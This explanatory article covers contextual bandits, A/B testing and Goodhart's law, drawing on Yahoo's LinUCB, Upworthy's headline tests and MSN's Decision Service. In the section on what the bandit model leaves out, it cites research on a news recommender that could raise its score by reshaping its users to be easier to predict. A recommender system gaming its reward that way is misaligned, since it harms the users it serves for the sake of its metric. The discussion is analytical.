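# Contextual bandits and A/B testing platforms as simple optimizing systems

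## What contextual bandits, A/B tests and Goodhart's law are

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system receives some facts about a situation, picks one action, observes the reward of that action only, and improves its choices as rewards come in. An A/B test is a randomized experiment that shows different versions of a product to different users and compares them on a metric. Search engines, shops, advertisers and news sites use both in their live services. Both are used to improve a measurable number, usually clicks or revenue. Goodhart's law is the observation that such a number tends to become a worse guide once people or machines use it as a target.

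For example, a news page might have room for one top story. Editors supply a pool of stories each morning, and the page must choose one for each visitor. The publisher wants visitors to leave well informed and come back the next day, but the page records only whether they clicked.

### The bandit protocol

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike and pay differently. Each machine is an "arm", and the literature uses "arm" and "action" for the same thing. On the news page the arms are the stories. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, wrote down the protocol for exactly this case. For each visitor:

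1. The algorithm observes the context, which consists of features of the visitor (location, age group, past reading) and of the stories in the pool.
2. It picks one story, using what it has learned from earlier visitors.
3. It receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates its rule with the new record of context, story and reward.

A policy is a rule that maps each context to an action. A very simple policy is to show politics to adults and sport to teenagers. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so a story's expected reward is its click-through rate, the share of people who click on it when they see it.

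The third step is the difficult one. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) compares it with image recognition, where the true label "dog" is enough to grade every guess the program could have made. A click on the football story gives the page no information about the election story, which it did not show. So the page has to explore, which means showing a story that does not look best now to learn its value.

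A page that doesn't explore can get stuck on a worse story. Suppose that morning commuters click on the election story 5% of the time, on the football story 4% and on a recipe 3%. By bad luck, only two of the first hundred commuters who see the election story click on it, so the page estimates its click rate at 2%. If the page always picks the story with the highest estimate, it switches to football, whose estimate settles near 4%, and never shows the election story to a commuter again. It therefore collects no data that could correct the 2% estimate, and over a million commuters it loses about 10,000 clicks.

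That shortfall is the regret. For T visitors, with contexts x₁ to x_T, it is

R(T) = Σₜ [ μ(xₜ, bₜ) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ]

where μ(x, a) is the probability that a visitor with context x clicks on story a, aₜ is the story the page showed to visitor t, and bₜ is the story with the highest click probability for that visitor. Nobody running a live page can compute regret, since it depends on the true probabilities. Theorists use it to compare algorithms.

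The simplest remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability ε the page shows a story at random, and with probability 1 − ε it shows the story with the highest estimate. At ε = 10%, each of the three stories keeps reaching at least 3% of commuters, so the election story, which is the best, eventually gets the highest estimate. Even then, one visitor in ten gets a random story. A random story draws clicks from 4% of visitors on average and the best story from 5%, so the page loses about 1,000 clicks per million commuters for as long as ε stays at 10%. Li and colleagues note that if ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the average regret per visitor falls to zero.

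Slivkins gives the rates for the basic bandit without contexts. If ε falls roughly as t^(−1/3), the expected regret of ε-greedy after t rounds grows about as fast as t^(2/3). Its known weakness is that its exploration ignores the results so far. When it explores, it is as likely to show a recipe that thousands of people have passed over as a story that arrived a minute ago. Algorithms that adapt their exploration to the results reduce the growth to about the square root of t. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means a regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000. One family of these algorithms adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the option with the highest sum, which makes it more likely to try stories nobody has seen. This family includes LinUCB, which Li and colleagues built for Yahoo's front page.

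The page could treat each kind of visitor as a context and run a separate bandit for each, but each bandit would learn only from its own visitors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) therefore turns to methods that share information between contexts. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reduces the task to prediction. The bandit estimates the reward of each action in the present context, then picks the action with the highest estimate as if the estimates were correct. A click-trained bandit on a news page is mostly a click predictor with some deliberate randomness added.

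### What the bandit model leaves out

In full reinforcement learning an action can change the situation in which the next action takes place, as a move in chess does. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the contextual bandit as the special case without this effect:

p(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ) = p(wₜ)

In words, the chance that a given context w comes up at time t is the same whatever came before and whatever the algorithm did. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses the weaker condition and assumes nothing about how contexts evolve. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, reinforcement learning tries to control the sequence of contexts, while a contextual bandit takes the sequence as given and maximizes reward along it. Either way, the bandit on the news page is not rewarded for how today's top story affects tomorrow's audience.

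Real pages do have such effects. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that the choice of ads on Bing affects how willing users are to return, how much advertisers later bid, and what data the click predictor learns from. On the news page, when a reader falls for a misleading headline and clicks, the log records a 1, but if she stays away the next day, it has no row for her that day.

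A learner of this kind is myopic, meaning its updates credit an action only with its immediate reward. Reinforcement learning usually weights later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so an action is credited with r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁ is the reward one step later. A myopic learner has γ = 0.

Myopia can be a safeguard. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that could raise its score by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's future inputs that its own outputs cause. Such a change increases reward only later, so a learner that counts only the present reward has no incentive to cause it. The paper adds that removing an incentive is different from forbidding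 the behaviour, which may still happen by accident. For example, a myopic page can drive away its patient readers even though no update rewarded it for doing so, and it then learns from the readers who remain.

### The A/B test

Suppose the publisher wonders whether larger pictures would improve the page. Comparing readers who happen to see large pictures with readers who do not would be a poor guide. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who saw more crashes and error messages cancelled less often. Heavy users see more crashes and also value the product more, so the correlation does not show that crashes reduce cancellations.

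An A/B test removes this kind of confusion by assigning each reader at random to version A, the existing page, or version B, the page with large pictures. Each reader sees the same version on every visit. The software logs what both groups do, and the team compares them at the end. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the pictures.

An A/B test compares versions on an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the metric or weighted set of metrics that decides which version wins. The OEC must be measurable during the test, ideally within one or two weeks, and the company must have reason to believe that improving it advances the company's long-term goals. Profit is unsuitable because raising prices increases it for a few weeks but may drive customers away afterwards. For the news page, the number of days on which a reader visits would be a better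 OEC than profit or raw clicks. Teams also set guardrail metrics, such as crashes or loading time, which a winning version must not worsen.

An A/B test can reliably detect a difference between groups only if it is large compared with random variation. If about 5% of readers click and each group has 10,000 readers, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so a real gain of 0.1 points can't be distinguished from noise. With a million readers in each group, the standard error falls to 0.03 points and the same gain is easy to detect. This matters because most gains are small; Kohavi, Tang and Xu put typical improvements to key metrics at 0.1% to 2%.

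Most tested ideas also fail to improve the metric they target. At Microsoft only a third succeeded, and in heavily optimized products such as Bing and Google the figure is about 10–20% on some measures. Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help and 900 do nothing. If the tests catch 80 of the good ideas, and 2.5% of the useless ones look like clear winners by luck, the team ships about 22 useless changes along with the 80 good ones. Some teams therefore test a promising change again and count only the gain from the second test.

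Slivkins describes a bandit algorithm called explore-first, which tries every arm a fixed number of times and then always uses the one with the best average. An A/B test is explore-first with two arms, no contexts, and a person deciding at the end. It has the same drawback, since half of the readers in the test get the worse version until the test ends. A/B tests also use data less efficiently than bandits when comparing policies, because every version needs its own share of traffic. A bandit that logs the probability of each choice can reuse one log to estimate how other policies would have done, using inverse propensity scoring.

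A single test stops when the team ships a version, but a platform that runs thousands of tests a year forms a continuing loop with the people who use it. The team writes a new version, the platform measures it, and the winner becomes the page that the next version has to beat. Kohavi, Tang and Xu compare the process to climbing a hill whose height is the OEC. This loop selects among versions of the page rather than among stories, as the bandit does, so its steps are much slower. Its candidates also come from people, who look at old results and think ahead before they propose a change.

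The platform can also assign credit for later effects than the bandit can. A two-week test can detect that readers of version B return less often, which a bandit trained on clicks cannot learn from its rewards. The versions in a test can themselves be bandits with different learning settings. The test is then an outer loop, a slower process that compares whole learners and keeps those that score better. It can select a learner for its effect on who comes back, even though the learner itself is myopic.

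### Goodhart effects

On the news page, clicks are a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for readers who leave well informed. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people call Goodhart's law. In the paper's notation, G is the goal and M is the metric. Someone who cannot see G keeps only the options with a high M.

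**Regressional.** The simplest model is M = G + noise. Selecting for high M selects for both high G and high noise. On the news page, noise is everything besides quality that draws clicks, such as a celebrity's name or an accidental tap. If quality and noise are normally distributed and vary equally from story to story, a story whose click rate is two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in quality. Having more visitors doesn't remove this discrepancy, because the celebrity's name draws clicks from them too. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also mild, because the most clicked story still has the highest expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule to correct the estimate downwards.

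In the **extremal** form, the relation between metric and goal may hold only over the range already observed. Suppose that in the page's archive, headlines that withheld a detail got more clicks, and the readers who clicked finished the article. The team then favours headlines that withhold more and more, until they reveal nothing. Clicks reach a record, but readers leave after five seconds. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, either the team fitted a straight line to a relation that was always curved, or the relation actually changes beyond some point, as when an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. *Embedded Agency* rates this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as optimization grows stronger.

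In the **causal** form of Goodhart's law, an intervention raises the metric without affecting the goal, even though the two are correlated. Readers who click a lot also renew their subscriptions more often, because an interest in news leads to both. The team splits every article over three pages, so reading one takes three clicks. Clicks go up, but interest in news and renewals stay the same.

Shared causes of this kind are easy to miss. Bottou and colleagues took two sets of 2,000 Bing result pages and found that users clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the predictor rated the top ad highly, and 6.2% when it did not. When they split the pages by the predicted appeal of the second ad, the relation reversed. Users clicked on the second ad less often when the top ad was rated highly, 4.8% against 5.1% in one group and 15.6% against 18.1% in the other. The overall figures are therefore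 a poor reason to place ads beneath popular ones. Bottou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people with something to buy click more on every ad. An A/B test guards against shared causes, so it can establish that splitting the articles raised clicks, but it doesn't show whether the additional clicks mean what clicks used to mean.

In **adversarial** Goodhart, other people act on the metric for their own ends. Suppose outside publishers supply some of the page's stories and earn money for each click. They study which headlines win the top place and write more like them, regardless of what the articles contain. Bottou and colleagues report the same behavior in search advertising, where some advertisers wrote deceptive ads that drew many clicks and led to spam sites. If the page itself created the incentive by paying per click, this is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a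 cobra effect, after the (possibly untrue) story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relation between goal and proxy, but in the regressional case, M = G + noise, the relation is the same before and after selection. A wider definition avoids this problem by treating a Goodhart effect as a gap between proxy and goal that appears or widens when people or machines use the proxy to select.

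In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. For example, the gap has a long tail if a few headlines draw far more clicks than their articles deserve. Those headlines then fill the top of the click ranking, and selecting hard for clicks can make the page worse than selecting mildly would.

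### Served model, loop and team

"The algorithm" on the news page can mean three things of different scope. One is the served model, the fixed copy of the policy that answers requests between two updates. Bad results during that time don't change it. Given the same context, it returns the same story or, if it explores, picks at random from the same probability distribution over stories.

The loop consists of the served model and the logging, learning and redeployment that change it. Agarwal and colleagues break it into four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. After the morning of bad results, the loop puts a different policy on the page by the afternoon, but none of its steps checks whether clicks are the right thing to count.

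Agarwal and colleagues call the choice of context features, actions and reward the "framing" of the problem, and their system leaves it to the team. The team can therefore replace the metric, as companies did when they found click-through rate too easy to game. An A/B platform has hardly any loop without its team, because the software assigns readers to versions, counts and compares the results, and people write the next version.

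Five facts are enough to set one such system beside another. For the news page they are:

| | Bandit | A/B platform with its team |
|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | One story for each visitor, from the editors' pool | One version of the page for all readers |
| What it observes | The context, the story it showed, and a click or no click | The metrics of both groups during the test |
| What it updates | The policy, after each visitor or each batch of visitors | The existing page, after a winning test |
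| How far ahead its credit reaches | To the click | To the end of the test, often one or two weeks |
| Who sets the metric | The team that defines the reward | The people who agree on the OEC |

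## Yahoo's front page: choosing a news story with LinUCB

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page was the Today Module. Human editors kept a pool of articles, mostly news, and refreshed it every hour. The module listed four articles from the pool as small pictures with titles, and featured one of the four with a large picture and a short summary. Li and colleagues treated the choice of the featured article as a contextual bandit problem, with a reward of 1 for a click.

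Their algorithm, LinUCB, only chooses which story to show. It can't write a headline or add an article, and it never processes the text of a story. For each visitor it receives a list of six numbers, x. Five of them measure how closely the visitor matches each of five groups of people with similar tastes, and the sixth is always 1. Li and colleagues derived the five numbers from more than a thousand facts about each visitor, such as age band, gender, location and past reading on Yahoo's sites, using click logs from September 2008 to find the groups.

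### How LinUCB scores an article

LinUCB assumes that the chance of a click on an article is a weighted sum of the visitor's six numbers. Each article has its own six weights, which the algorithm has to estimate. For this purpose it stores a 6 × 6 matrix A and a list of six numbers b for every article, and then works as follows:

1. When editors add an article, LinUCB sets its A to the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and its b to zeros.
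2. When a visitor arrives, it estimates each article's weights as θ = A⁻¹b.
3. It gives each article the score xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).
4. It shows the article with the highest score, breaking ties arbitrarily, and records the reward r.
5. For that article only, it adds xxᵀ to A and r·x to b.

Step 2 is ridge regression, which fits the weights to past clicks while keeping them small. The identity matrix in step 1 limits their size, so a new article doesn't get an extreme estimate after one or two lucky clicks.

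In step 3, xᵀθ is the estimated click rate for this visitor, and the term with the square root is the confidence width. Their sum is an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest click rate that is still plausible given the data. The number α sets the confidence width. If the linear assumption holds and clicks are independent, α = 2.36 is enough for the true click rate to lie within that width of the estimate at least 95% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that such values may be larger than is useful, so they chose α by trying different values on one day of past data.

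The width depends on the visitor as well as the article. Suppose there are only two kinds of visitor, sports fans with x = (1, 0) and politics readers with x = (0, 1). If 99 sports fans and no politics readers have seen an article, its A has 100 and 1 on the diagonal. With α = 1, the width is 1/√100 = 0.1 for sports fans and 1 for politics readers, so LinUCB adds a bonus ten times as large when a politics reader arrives.

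The arithmetic is easiest with a single feature that always equals 1. Then A is the number of showings plus one, b is the number of clicks, and with α = 1 the score is

clicks / (showings + 1) + 1 / √(showings + 1)

Here is how the score works out for two articles, P and Q:

| | Showings | Clicks | Estimate | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Q | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
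| Q, later | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q, one showing after that | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.196 |

LinUCB shows Q, which nobody has clicked on, ahead of P, which one visitor in ten clicks on. If the next visitor clicks on Q, its score rises to 1/10 + 1/√10 = 0.42 and it stays in the featured place. If nobody clicks on Q, its score ties with P's after 24 showings and falls below it after the 25th. P's width then shrinks as more visitors see it, which lowers P's score, so LinUCB soon shows Q a few more times. But if Q still gets no clicks and P's estimate stays at 10%, LinUCB stops showing Q by about its 99th showing, when Q's width has fallen to 0.10.

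LinUCB evaluates one formula per article and picks the article with the highest score. It has no representation of later visitors and doesn't compare sequences of actions, so it showed Q repeatedly without calculating whether giving up some clicks now would teach it something useful for later. Li and colleagues point out that the bonus is closely related to how much one more showing would reduce the uncertainty about an article. But the formula doesn't take into account whether that information will be used, so Q gets the same bonus whether a million visitors are still to come or the next visitor is the last.

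LinUCB does not plan ahead. The review article *Content Recommendation on Web Portals* (2013) considers a page with two articles and exactly 100 visits to come, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of recommendations. A method that looked for the best strategy over all 100 visits would have no reason to explore on the last one. The foresight behind LinUCB came from the researchers who proved that bonuses of this kind keep regret low over many rounds.

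### Replay on random traffic

Li and colleagues had no click data for articles the page hadn't shown, so they evaluated new algorithms with replay, a method that needs a log of randomly chosen articles. Yahoo had such a log because it chose articles at random for a small share of visits, the "random bucket".

Replay goes through the log one visit at a time. Suppose the first visitor saw a recipe, but LinUCB, given the same visitor and pool, picks the football story. The program discards this visit and leaves LinUCB unchanged. The second visitor saw the football story and clicked. LinUCB also picks the football story, so the program counts a click and lets LinUCB update A and b. LinUCB's estimated click rate is the average reward over the matching visits.

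Replay works because the logged articles were chosen at random. If the page had shown football only to football fans, every match on the football story would involve a fan, and the story would look more popular than it is. With K articles, each visit matches with probability 1/K regardless of the visitor or LinUCB's pick, so the matching visits are a fair sample. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of visitors, articles and clicks is then exactly as likely in replay as on the live page, provided that each visit is an independent draw from the same population. Replay discards most of the log, keeping about 1.8 million of 36 million visits when the pool has 20 articles.

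Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million visits from 1 May 2009, then ran it once on the visits from 3 to 9 May. They put this second set at over 33 million in the abstract and at about 36 million in the description of the experiment. For each algorithm they estimated two click rates. In the "learning bucket" the algorithm explores. In the "deployment bucket", which would serve most visitors, the page simply shows the article with the highest current estimate, without any bonus. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice:

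| | Uses visitor features | Deployment | Learning | Deployment, learning from 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound | No | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy with LinUCB's regression | Yes | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB with some weights shared between articles | Yes | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

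The paper's headline result is that LinUCB achieved a 12.5% lift over context-free ε-greedy in the deployment bucket (1.795 against 1.596). Most of this lift comes from the visitor features, since ε-greedy with the same regression as LinUCB already gets a lift of 10.8%. Without visitor features there was little to gain, because even a policy that knew each article's overall click rate in advance reached only 1.615.

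The uncertainty bonus matters more while the algorithm is learning. In the learning bucket, LinUCB's click rate was about a quarter higher than that of ε-greedy with the same regression. The bonus also helped more when data were scarce, as they would be with a much larger pool of articles. Sharing some weights between articles helped further with scarce data, because LinUCB could then use clicks on one story to predict clicks on similar ones.

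### What ran live

The 12.5% lift is an offline result. In this experiment no visitor to Yahoo saw an article because LinUCB had chosen it.

A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), tested whether replay agrees with live traffic. Li, Chu and colleagues ran three algorithms other than LinUCB on the live page, with roughly two to three million views a day for each. The first showed everybody the article with the highest estimated click rate. The second did the same within each of 18 groups defined by age and gender. The third predicted clicks from visitor features, using a separate logistic regression for each article. All three relied on a random bucket for exploration.

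Replayed click rates did not exactly match live ones. Sometimes a business rule forced an article onto the live page for a while, and the log didn't record this. Li and colleagues therefore divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live click rate and compared this ratio across algorithms on the same day. The ratio was nearly the same for the two simpler algorithms, with a slope of 1.019 over 16 days in 2009. The slope between the simplest algorithm and the logistic regression was 1.113 over 18 days in 2010.

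Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares algorithms reliably, which seems fair for large differences. But if the fitted line passes close to zero, a slope of 1.113 means that replay was off by about 11%, in one direction or the other, when comparing a personalized algorithm with an unpersonalized one. LinUCB's lift over ε-greedy comes from such a comparison and is only slightly larger than that error.

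The independence assumption is also a problem. A live page that keeps showing the article currently performing best may show it to the same person several times, and that person is presumably less likely to click with each view. In the random bucket, the same person mostly sees different articles. For one of their checks, Li and colleagues corrected for this by counting consecutive views of the same article as a single view.

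The system Yahoo deployed was simpler than LinUCB. Agarwal, Chen and colleagues describe it in *Online Models for Content Optimization*, for a module with the same four slots. Editors kept a pool of 16 articles. The system tried them out in the random bucket and featured the article with the best current score in the serving bucket. It updated its click estimates every five minutes, since clicks arrived 2 to 10 minutes after a view. Editors could override the choice, for example to feature breaking news immediately.

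In a month-long live test, this approach drew significantly more clicks than the editors' own placement. Adding visitor features made the predictions more accurate but didn't increase clicks further. Agarwal, Chen and colleagues think this was mainly because the pool wasn't varied enough to suit different tastes.

This is the best live evidence to compare with LinUCB's replayed lift, most of which came from visitor features, and it points the other way. The models and articles were different, so it doesn't refute the replay result, but it makes it hard to say how much of the 12.5% lift would have held up on the live page. Yahoo did later personalize the module. According to Digiday's *Inside Yahoo's Content Algorithm*, a later system called C.O.R.E. published 45,000 versions of it every five minutes, and Yahoo claimed a billion clicks a month.

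### What a click rewards

All of these algorithms maximize clicks. *Content Recommendation on Web Portals* lists other possible objectives, such as time spent, return visits and sharing, but uses the click rate as its main score because clicks are the main signal that users give. Yahoo's editors limited the effects of maximizing clicks, because the algorithms could only promote articles that the editors had let into the pool.

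The best public evidence on what gets clicks comes from Upworthy, a US publisher founded in 2012 to bring "stuff that matters" to a large audience. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025), the founders changed the caption of one early success from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is ...", and the video drew 17 million views. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have watched it under the old caption.

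Upworthy then made such comparisons routine. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 of its A/B tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The tests ran from January 2013 to April 2015 and assigned viewers to versions 538 million times. In each test, writers prepared several "packages" for one article, each with a headline and an image. The website randomly assigned a package to each browser session and recorded whether the viewer clicked. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped the test when they were satisfied, and chose a package to publish, which was not always the one with the most clicks.

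Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used these tests to measure the effect of negative words. After a pilot on one part of the archive, they registered their hypotheses and tested them on another part, which had 22,743 experiments. Removing those that didn't vary the headline left 12,448 experiments, with 53,699 headlines and 205 million views. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length, complexity and date.

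In a headline of average length (15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word brings it to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 views. Words for sadness increased clicks, while words for joy and fear reduced them. The result for anger was inconclusive. These results don't support Robertson and colleagues' expectation that fear and anger would raise clicks.

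Upworthy randomized headlines, though, and its writers decided which ones got negative words. In one test, a headline about a rape at work and a boss's attempt to silence the victim had a click rate of 0.92%. Another headline for the same story, which asked people who support the troops to give it 12 minutes, had a click rate of 0.21%. By the study's dictionary, the first has one negative word and the second has one positive word, but only the first tells the reader what the story is about. Random assignment shows that the first headline drew more clicks, but the regression has to separate the effect of tone from the other differences between headlines. The 2.3% is therefore less certain than the result of any single large test.

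Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report in *Author Correction* that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, may not have assigned headlines properly at random. The affected tests ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have served everybody one version for a while and then switched to the next, so the groups could differ in when they visited. Matias and colleagues advise leaving these tests out of any causal analysis.

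The correction made little difference to the findings on negative words. Matias (2024) reports that Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues did the same for *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words increase clicks.

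### Clicks as a proxy

All the headlines in an Upworthy test lead to the same article, so the article's quality can't explain differences in their click rates. In a test of four headlines for a story about cannabis, the highest click rate was 0.94% and the lowest was 0.58%.

When a publisher is choosing a headline for an article worth reading, one that brings in 60% more readers does some good. But the headline's effect on clicks becomes a problem when a system uses clicks to choose between articles. LinUCB learns one set of weights for an article together with its headline and picture, so it can't separate their effects on clicks. If a weak article has the 0.94% headline and a good one has the 0.58% headline, LinUCB will learn to favor the weak article. Data from more visitors would make its click estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this.

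At Upworthy, the headlines also changed in response to the metric. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for each story before choosing the most promising to test. Other publishers copied the style, and in March 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". In 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer such headlines. Click rates fell over the period covered by the archive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new, though a change in Upworthy's audience could have had the same effect.

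None of this shows that the winning headlines left readers worse off. The archive records how many views and clicks each headline got, but not whether the people who clicked finished the article, felt misled or came back. It gives the length of visits only as a daily average for the whole site. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt, and note that a preference for negative headlines doesn't mean that reading them made people feel worse. Yahoo's replay log also doesn't show whether readers were worse off.

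## Microsoft's Decision Service on the MSN homepage

In January 2016, a contextual bandit became the default way of ordering news stories on the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's web portal. It ran on live traffic, whereas Yahoo's researchers had tested LinUCB only on recorded visits. The software behind it, the Decision Service, can run the same kind of loop for other applications, such as setting activity targets on a health device or assigning jobs to computer clusters. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe the system and its first results in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, which they revised in 2017 as *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*.

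MSN's editors select and rank the articles, about 20 on a typical day. Before the Decision Service, the homepage used the editors' ranking, which had done better than several earlier attempts at machine learning.

### One request through the loop

When a logged-in visitor opens the homepage, her visit goes through four steps:

1. Explore. MSN's server collects the context, which includes her age, her location, the kinds of stories she has clicked on before, and the topic of each article. The current policy names the article it predicts is best for her. The server applies the ε-greedy rule with ε = 33%, so about a third of visits get a random article from the pool in the top slot instead.
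2. Log. The server sends the context, the chosen article and the probability of that choice to a logging service, under a key that is unique to the visit. This starts a ten-minute timer. If she clicks, her browser reports the click under the same key. When the timer runs out, the logging service joins everything into one record.
3. Learn. A separate program reads the finished records and adjusts the weights of the policy.
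4. Deploy. Every five minutes the servers receive a new copy of the policy.

A click therefore takes roughly 10 to 15 minutes to affect what later visitors see, and the served model stays fixed for five minutes at a time. Most of this delay is deliberate. With every adjustable delay set to its minimum, Agarwal and colleagues measured 7.3 seconds from the end of a visit to a policy trained on it.

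MSN trains the policy on clicks in the most prominent slot and uses the same policy to fill the other slots. Treating a whole arrangement of stories as one action would be impractical, since 20 articles can fill just four slots in 116,280 ways.

MSN chose a high exploration rate, 33%, because stories age quickly and clicks are rare. As a rule of thumb, the number of clicks that arrive while click rates hold steady should be much larger than the number of actions times the number of features. MSN's data had about 1,000 features per article, so with 20 articles the page needs far more than 20,000 clicks before the news changes.

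The random draw also makes the log useful for evaluating policies that never ran. LinUCB always shows the article with the highest score, so its own log would lack this randomness.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose the pool has 10 articles and the current policy favours the election story for a certain kind of visitor. Each article gets a tenth of the random draws, or 3.3% of visits. The election story gets another 67%, so its probability of being shown is 70.3%.

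Now an analyst wants to know how a different policy would do, one that shows these visitors the football story. The page has shown them football in only 3.3% of visits, so each of those visits has to stand for about 30. Inverse propensity scoring does this by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. With 10,000 visits and results exactly in line with the true click rates, the figures are:

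| | Election story | Football story |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being shown | 0.703 | 0.033 |
| Visits that saw it | 7,030 | 330 |
| True click rate | 5% | 6% |
| Clicks | about 352 | about 20 |
| Weight of each click | 1.42 | 30.3 |
| Weighted clicks per 10,000 visits | about 500 | about 600 |
| Estimated click rate | 5% | 6% |

For a general policy π, the estimate from N logged visits is

V(π) = (1/N) Σₜ 1[π(xₜ) = aₜ] · rₜ / pₜ

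where xₜ is the context, aₜ the article the page showed, rₜ the reward and pₜ the probability of that choice. The bracket equals 1 if π would have picked the same article and 0 if not.

To see why this works, take one visitor with context x. The page shows her article a with probability p(a), and she then clicks with probability μ(x, a). The expected contribution of her visit is

Σₐ p(a) · 1[π(x) = a] · μ(x, a) / p(a) = μ(x, π(x))

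The two probabilities cancel, and the sum reduces to the click rate of the article that π would have picked. So the estimate is right on average, provided that the page had some chance of showing that article. If p(a) is zero for an article, the analyst cannot learn how it would have done, however much data there is.

The replay method at Yahoo needed a log in which every article had the same probability of being shown. Inverse propensity scoring also works when the probabilities differ, so MSN can learn from all its traffic instead of a separate random bucket.

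The weighting makes the estimates noisier. In the example, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for the football story, compared with 0.26 points for the election story, so 10,000 visits are far too few to conclude that football is better. A few lucky clicks, each counting 30 times, could reverse the order.

MSN's first experiment performed poorly for a related reason. The software had recorded a visit without a click as −1 and a click as 0, instead of the usual 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which article is best. But most visits end without a click, so at a probability of 0.033, nearly every explored visit adds −30 to the sum instead of 0. With a click rate of 5%, this makes the variance of the estimate about 18 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues traced the poor result to this encoding and changed the learning algorithm to handle such encodings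 better.

### Many policies from one log

A single record can count towards any number of policies. If a 28-year-old saw the football story with probability 0.033 and clicked, her visit adds 30 to the total of every policy that would have shown her football. That includes policies that show football to everyone, to people under 30, or to people who read about sport last week. An analyst can even think up the policy after the visit.

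In A/B tests, by contrast, K policies that share N visits have only N/K each. Agarwal and colleagues compare the widths of the resulting confidence intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K estimates from the shared log are within a margin proportional to

√( log(K/δ) / (εN) )

where ε is the smallest probability that any article has, here 0.033 and not 33%. For separate A/B tests the margin is proportional to

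√( K · log(K/δ) / N )

The two formulas differ only in that K replaces 1/ε, which is about 30. Ignoring constants, the shared log needs 15 times as many visits as an A/B test to compare two policies equally well. The methods break even at about 30 policies, and with 1,000 policies the A/B tests need 33 times as many visits as the log. With a million policies, the log needs only about 70% more visits than with 1,000 (at δ = 5%), because K appears only inside the logarithm in its formula.

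Instead of checking a few candidate policies, the learning step at MSN searches for the one with the highest estimated reward among all those it can express as a list of weights. Trying each one would take far too long, so the learning step treats the search as a kind of classification in which picking the wrong article carries a penalty estimated from the log.

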